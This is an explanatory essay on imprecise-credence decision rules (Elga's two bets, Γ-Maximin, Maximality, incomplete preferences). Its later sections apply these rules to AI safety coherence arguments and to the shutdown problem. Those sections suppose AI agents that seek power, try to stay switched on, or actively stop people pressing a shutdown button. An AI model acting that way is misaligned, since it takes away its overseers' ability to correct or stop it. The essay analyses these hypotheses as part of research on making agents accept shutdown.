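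In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) explain the difference by comparing a credal set to a committee. Each member has sharp credences and would welcome the evidence if she alone could decide what to do with it. But the committee decides by Γ-Maximin, and every member can predict that it will decline the bet whatever it learns, so they all agree to pay to avoid the evidence. Bradley and Steele liken this foresight to that of Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew what he would do when he heard the sirens. The same foresight keeps Chandler's agent from refusing both bets, but here it leads her to pay.

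Bradley and Steele consider it irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they keep imprecise credences. They prefer a rule that never obliges an agent to pay, even if it sometimes permits her to, and they prove that Maximality is such a rule. In the coin example, the best use of the information is worth at least 2.5 on every credence function, so paying to avoid it cannot be better on every function for every way she might use the answer. Here they apply their 2014 standard to information. This standard is little help to Chandler, because Maximality also permits an agent to refuse both bets.

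Bradley also objects that Γ-Maximin is "too precise". Credal sets were introduced partly to describe people who cannot rank some of their options, but Γ-Maximin ranks them all. With the interval [0.1, 0.8], it places "A only" above "B only" because their lowest expected values are −5 and −7.5. Yet the function with p = 0.8 puts "B only" ahead by 15, and an agent with so little evidence might reasonably have no preference. Her imprecision still shows in the gap between her buying and selling prices, but the rule does not let her suspend judgement between two options.

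### Agents who cannot predict themselves

Mahtani challenges the assumption of foresight. Most people offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains in London at midday on some distant date would buy it for 0.01 and refuse it at 0.99. At 0.45 they would waver, and whichever way they decided, they could easily have decided otherwise on the same evidence and with the same preferences. If the bet were on a fair coin instead, they would waver only at 0.5. Mahtani holds that such unstable betting over a range of prices is typical of people with imprecise credences.

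Once an agent has refused Bet A, taking Bet B is equivalent to paying 10 for a ticket that returns 25 if H is true, or 0.4 per unit of prize. That price lies inside the interval [0.1, 0.8], so Mahtani expects her to decide on a whim. The agent therefore cannot know in advance whether she will take Bet B, and the backward induction in Chandler's proof cannot start. Mahtani says this defeats every reply that relies on such a prediction, whether it uses Γ-Maximin, Γ-Maximax or a more elaborate rule. Elga's Plan and Sequence proposals avoid this problem because they can allow unstable betting in general and still forbid refusing both of these bets, but his own objections to them remain.

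The argument works well against the idea that Γ-Maximin explains why ordinary people would not refuse both bets, but it is weaker against Chandler. An agent who knows that she follows Γ-Maximin will refuse a price of 0.4 every time if she holds no other bet, so her betting is stable even though her credence is imprecise. Mahtani grants that such cases may exist, and therefore calls instability a typical but not a necessary feature of imprecise credences. Elga's thesis is that no perfectly rational agent has imprecise credences, so one coherent example of such an agent is enough to answer it. Mahtani would reply that an agent like this no longer resembles the people whose wavering made imprecise credences plausible. But thin evidence also made them plausible, as in Elga's own example of the bag with the jellyfish, and it could leave even a steady bettor without an exact credence.

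Mahtani argues that Elga's position also has a problem. If someone with sharp credences can waver, then having sharp credences does not explain why refusing both bets is irrational. If they cannot, then everyone who wavers over a bet on the weather is irrational. Elga could say that such people fall short of an ideal, and Bayesians have long accepted that everyone does. But refusing both bets is stupid in the everyday sense, and to explain that, he would have to say that nearly everyone is stupid in that sense too.

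### Rules that recommend against themselves

Richard Pettigrew's fourth John Locke Lecture, given at Oxford in 2025, draws on joint work with Catrin Campbell-Moore and Jason Konek. Its handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (Pettigrew 2025), describes two bets on a tennis match. The first pays 2 if Paolini wins and loses 1 if she does not, and the second has these payoffs reversed. Together they pay 1 for certain. Pettigrew writes that some credal sets, combined with Γ-Maximin, require the agent to decline both.

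This holds only for a myopic agent, who judges each bet separately, so it does not contradict Chandler. If her probability that Paolini wins is [0.1, 0.8], the worst-case values of the two bets are −0.7 and −0.4, and she declines both. A sophisticated agent accepts both, for the same reason as in Elga's problem.

Pettigrew does not rest his case on such sequences. In an earlier draft, *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023), he argued that they show only that a rule does badly in one special situation, and that it might make up for this elsewhere. He tests whether it does by applying the rule to the choice of strategy. An agent who does not yet know which decision she will face can choose a strategy that fixes what to do in each possible case, and she can use her own decision rule to compare strategies. If, by that rule, she must reject the strategy of following it, the rule undermines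 itself.

Bets A and B are enough to show the problem. Suppose an agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] will be offered only one of them, chosen by a fair coin. Γ-Maximin requires her to decline either bet, since their lowest expected values are −5 and −7.5. Now suppose she must leave instructions with a broker before the coin lands. Telling him to accept whichever bet comes has an expected value of half of 15 − 25p plus half of 25p − 10, which is 2.5 on every credence function. Telling him to decline has an expected value of 0. Γ-Maximin therefore requires her to have the broker accept a bet that it would require her to decline herself. Foresight doesn't help her when the offer arrives, because no second bet is coming to remove the risk of the first.

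Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, use an example built on Ellsberg's urn. The agent has an even chance of facing either of two choices, and in each Γ-Maximin selects the bet with known odds. That strategy has an expected value of £5 whichever ball comes out, while the opposite strategy has an expected value of £6.

Pettigrew judges Γ-Maximin less harshly in the lecture than in the joint paper. In the handout, he calls a rule weakly self-undermining if it rejects some of the strategies that comply with it, and strongly self-undermining if it rejects all of them. He lists Γ-Maximin, along with E-Admissibility and Maximality, as "sometimes weakly self-undermining". In the paper, Pettigrew and colleagues say that Γ-Maximin undermines itself in the strong sense, at least for certain ways of being uncertain about which decision will come. The stronger claim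 is correct for both the paper's own example and the broker, because in each case only one strategy complies with Γ-Maximin, and Γ-Maximin rejects it. According to the abstract published in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025, popular rules for imprecise probabilities "never straightforwardly undermine themselves", which fits E-Admissibility and Maximality but not Γ-Maximin.

E-Admissibility does better because it allows more. It permits the agent to decline Bet A if she is offered A, and to decline Bet B if she is offered B, but it rejects the strategy of declining whichever bet she is offered. On every function, that strategy is worse by 2.5 than accepting whichever she is offered. E-Admissibility still permits her to accept Bet A and decline Bet B, which is the best strategy on the function with p = 0.1. In general, if she regards the decision she will face as independent of the state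 of the world, E-Admissibility permits only strategies that follow a single function throughout. Pettigrew and colleagues ask how much such an agent differs from someone who has a sharp credence, chosen from those her evidence allows.

Pettigrew argues that a correct theory of rationality could not undermine itself, because one of its true verdicts would then be that using it is irrational. He adds that the charge of self-undermining, unlike Elga's charge, does not depend on whether a loss spread over several decisions is a sign of irrationality. For Γ-Maximin, though, the broker example resembles the coin example. Accepting a bet without knowing which one it is has a value of 2.5 on every function, but the agent declines once she finds out. A defender who can accept that she would pay to avoid this information has already accepted that her rule's advice will change once she gets it.

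Someone who cannot accept this might say the agent should choose a strategy in advance and keep to it when the offer comes. This is resolute choice, the idea behind the Plan proposal that Elga rejected in 2010. In the broker's case, she would then accept either bet by itself, as would an agent with a sharp credence between 0.4 and 0.6.

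## What the exchange implies for coherence arguments about AI agents, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers on AI safety use arguments much like Elga's to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the usual form of these "coherence arguments" in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
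2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent such agents as maximising expected utility.

One strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. People usually support the second step by arguing that training, competition or the agent's own self-correction will remove behaviour that gives something up and gains nothing in return. Those who accept the conclusion often add that such agents will seek power and resources and resist attempts to shut them down or change their goals.

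Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker claim that these arguments show a pressure on AI systems towards such behavior. The pressure may not be strong everywhere, because an agent loses nothing from a losing sequence it never faces. Companies survive, for example, even though boards that vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

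The two-bet case bears on the first step. An agent with a credal set has no single probability function for calculating expected utility, so the argument implies that it will choose badly in some sequence of decisions. Elga thought the two-bet case was such a sequence.

### Where foresight helps and where it fails

Suppose developers train an AI agent on the two-bet problem and penalise it whenever it refuses both bets. The agent initially follows Γ-Maximin, has a credence interval of [0.1, 0.8] and judges each bet alone, so it refuses both. Training could stop this by giving the agent a sharp credence. Chandler's result implies that training could also stop it by teaching the agent to consider Bet B before answering on Bet A. Either change avoids the penalty, so the penalty alone need not produce sharp credences.

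An agent cured in the second way still differs from an expected utility maximiser. If Bet A is the only bet it will ever get, it declines, and it does the same with Bet B. No sharp credence fits both refusals if the agent values money linearly. (The assumption about money matters. If utility can attach to anything, including the act of declining a bet, then any behaviour at all maximises expected utility for some utility function, and the conclusion predicts nothing.)

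But the same agent follows a dominated strategy in the earlier coin example, where it would pay up to 2.5 to avoid hearing whether the coin matched H. If it pays 1 and then takes the coin bet, it ends up with 14 on heads and −11 on tails. It could have listened for free and taken the bet whatever it heard, which would have left it with 15 or −10, better by 1 in every case. So the first step of the coherence argument holds for Chandler's agent, even though Elga's bets do not prove it.

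The result has other limits as an answer to coherence arguments. The permissive rules still allow an agent to refuse both bets, and the proof for Γ-Maximin applies only to an agent that can predict its own choices. An AI system that can run its own decision procedure on a hypothetical offer might predict its choices better than a person can, though further training could make those predictions wrong.

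An agent that follows Γ-Maximin would also be no less goal-directed than an expected utility maximiser, since the rule ranks every option. If staying switched on is worth at least 5 on every function in the credal set and being switched off is worth 0, both agents will try to stay on. Someone who worries about the conclusion of the coherence argument should therefore be little reassured if an agent escapes it by following Γ-Maximin.

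### Infra-Bayesianism

The agent in the coin example goes wrong because it expects to abandon a good plan once it hears the news. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, avoids this with a different way of updating. The theory is meant for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly, so each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, which can specify some regularities and leave the rest open. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility.

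In ordinary updating, the agent conditions each probability function in the set on what it has learned and ignores the possibilities it has ruled out. An infra-Bayesian agent also records, for each function, how probable the evidence was and how much utility it would have expected if the evidence had been different.

In the coin example, the agent's best plan is to take the bet whatever it hears, which is worth 2.5 on every credence function. Suppose it then hears that the coin and H match. On a function that gives H probability p, taking the bet now contributes 12.5p − 5 to the plan's value. Taking it if they had not matched contributes 7.5 − 12.5p, so the total is 2.5 for every p. If the agent declines now, only the second amount is left, which is −2.5 at p = 0.8. So it takes the bet as planned and has no reason to pay to avoid the news.

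This method works in general. Γ-Maximin never selects an option if another is better in every case, so an agent that uses it to choose a complete plan, and then follows that plan, never ends up with a plan that is worse than another in every case. Thornley's definition of dominance is slightly broader, since it also covers a plan that is worse in one case and equal in the rest. Chandler notes that Γ-Maximin can allow such options when some credence function gives no probability to the cases where they differ from the better option. He mentions that one could ban them, though he finds this somewhat ad hoc.

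Elga would object that the agent gives weight to consequences that are no longer possible, which his argument about Sally rules out. But that argument is about what rationality can demand. It gives no reason to doubt that engineers could build such an agent, or that training could produce one.

A defender of the coherence argument has a better reply in the complete class theorem. On Thornley's statement of it, a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which Γ-Maximin provides. In the earlier broker example, where a coin decides which of the two bets the agent is offered, an infra-Bayesian agent accepts either one, just as it would with a sharp credence of 0.5. If it made one plan for its whole existence,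 an observer might never be able to tell it from an expected utility maximiser. But its apparent credence would depend on the offers it expected as well as on its evidence about H.

### Imprecise beliefs and incomplete preferences

Thornley objects to the first step on other grounds. The theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which many people cite in its support, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The theorem is not about dominated strategies, so connecting the two requires a separate argument that an agent who violates an axiom will lose out in some series of trades. Such "money-pump" arguments need further assumptions.

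Chandler's agent violates independence, which requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer an even chance of X or Z to an even chance of Y or Z. The agent prefers no bet to Bet A, but it prefers an even chance of A or B to an even chance of no bet or B. The first gamble has an expected value of 2.5 on every probability function, while the second has an expected value of −3.75 at worst.

Thornley is interested in agents that violate completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between them, even after we add a dollar to the egg. If she were indifferent, she would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, so she has what he calls a preferential gap.

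Imprecise beliefs can also create gaps in preference, but learning more can close them. Under Maximality, an agent with the interval [0.1, 0.8] has no preference between "A only" and "B only". Once it learns whether H is true, it prefers whichever bet has won. The owner of the egg and the album, however, already knows what each option contains, so no further fact about the world would settle her choice.

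| Agent | Beliefs | Ranks all outcomes? | Ranks all gambles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | sharp | yes | yes |
| Follower of Γ-Maximin | imprecise | yes | yes |
| Follower of Maximality or E-Admissibility | imprecise | yes | no |
| Agent with Thornley's gaps | may be sharp | no | no |

The money pump against incomplete preferences closely resembles Elga's two bets. The agent can take the egg with a dollar, or move on to a choice between the album and the egg alone. It may move on, because it doesn't prefer the egg and dollar to the album, and then take the egg, because it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It has then lost a dollar for nothing. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley discusses a related puzzle about a person who cannot compare two holidays, scuba diving and a safari. He argues that people can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time.

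Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option that the agent strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. He assumes that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards from later choices. Such an agent moves on only if at least one later option is no worse than anything it gives up. If it strictly prefers another later option to that one, then by transitivity the other option is no worse either, so the policy allows it too. The policy therefore never makes the agent act against a strict preference.

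Thornley does not discuss Elga or Chandler, but his policy also repairs the permissive rules in the two-bet problem. An agent that refuses Bet A gives up the chance of holding both bets, so under the policy it may not end up with neither, and it accepts Bet B. This is close to the Sequence proposal that Elga rejected, and he could raise the Sally objection again. But to save the coherence argument, someone would have to show that capable agents will not follow such a policy, and the Sally case is not evidence of that.

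In the comments on the essay, a critic called its title misleading and proved a small theorem that an agent no one can money-pump must have preferences without cycles. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that it falls well short of showing that such an agent maximises expected utility. In the end they agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. The critic also thought it more important to ask why an AI system would have goals at all, which coherence arguments do not answer.

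### Petersen's rule and the shutdown problem

Sami Petersen turned the idea into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to take a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. In Elga's problem, an agent that follows E-Admissibility is unexploitable but not opportunistic. That is enough for Bradley and Steele, but Elga's premise requires agents to be opportunistic.

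Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may pick any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan strictly dominated at an earlier stage. He proves that this rule makes agents opportunistic, both those that reconsider their plans at every step and those that use backward induction. For the first group, he has to assume that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. He assumes sharp beliefs throughout, so his theorems do not cover an agent with a credal set. He cites neither Elga nor Chandler.

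Petersen aimed to defend Thornley's proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown. An agent with no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later has no reason to spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Critics feared that avoiding dominated strategies would gradually lead such an agent to form the missing preferences. Petersen argues that this does not happen when the agent knows which choices lie ahead. When it faces unexpected options, it may form some of them, but he proves a limit on how many.

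In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied that the rule completes the agent's preferences at the start, because the agent picks one of several permissible plans and then behaves as if it preferred that plan to the others. If that plan leaves the button unpressed, he argued, the agent might actively stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that picking the album once doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick the egg next time. He agreed that his rule is not enough to make an agent accept shutdown and that Thornley's proposal also needs its other conditions.

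Both points are right, but Wentworth's matters more for predicting what a particular system will do, because that system makes its choices only once. Thornley wants an agent that has goals. In the 2025 version of his proposal, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at each time. Such an agent could still try to get around people who obstruct its work but don't shut it down.

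### A forum debate in July 2026

In a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Elga's paper, the commenter Michael St Jules argued that an agent with imprecise beliefs should accept Bet A because this rules out refusing both bets. He compared accepting and refusing Bet A case by case. In some cases accepting is better and in the others the two options are incomparable, so he would decide by the cases where accepting is better.

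With the interval [0.1, 0.8], whether accepting Bet A is better than refusing it depends on what the agent would do about Bet B after each choice. If the agent would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A but refuse it after refusing Bet A, it ends up with both bets or neither, and accepting Bet A is better by 5. In the other three combinations, neither choice is better on every function, so there is no combination in which refusing Bet A is better.

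Like Chandler, St Jules uses backward induction, but his argument would also help the permissive rules, which Chandler showed to fail. It adds the principle that an agent may ignore cases where it cannot compare the results, which is not part of E-Admissibility. Even with this principle, the argument gives no answer for an agent that is sure it will make the same decision on Bet B whether or not it takes Bet A, since it cannot compare the results in any of the cases it then faces.

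The person who posted the paper objected that imprecise probabilities are supposed to leave the agent free to accept or reject Bet A. St Jules replied that they need not always do so. Either choice would be permissible if Bet A were offered alone, but here the agent knows that Bet B is coming. He had first compared the problem to cases where people need to bind themselves in advance, but corrected himself because backward induction requires no commitment.
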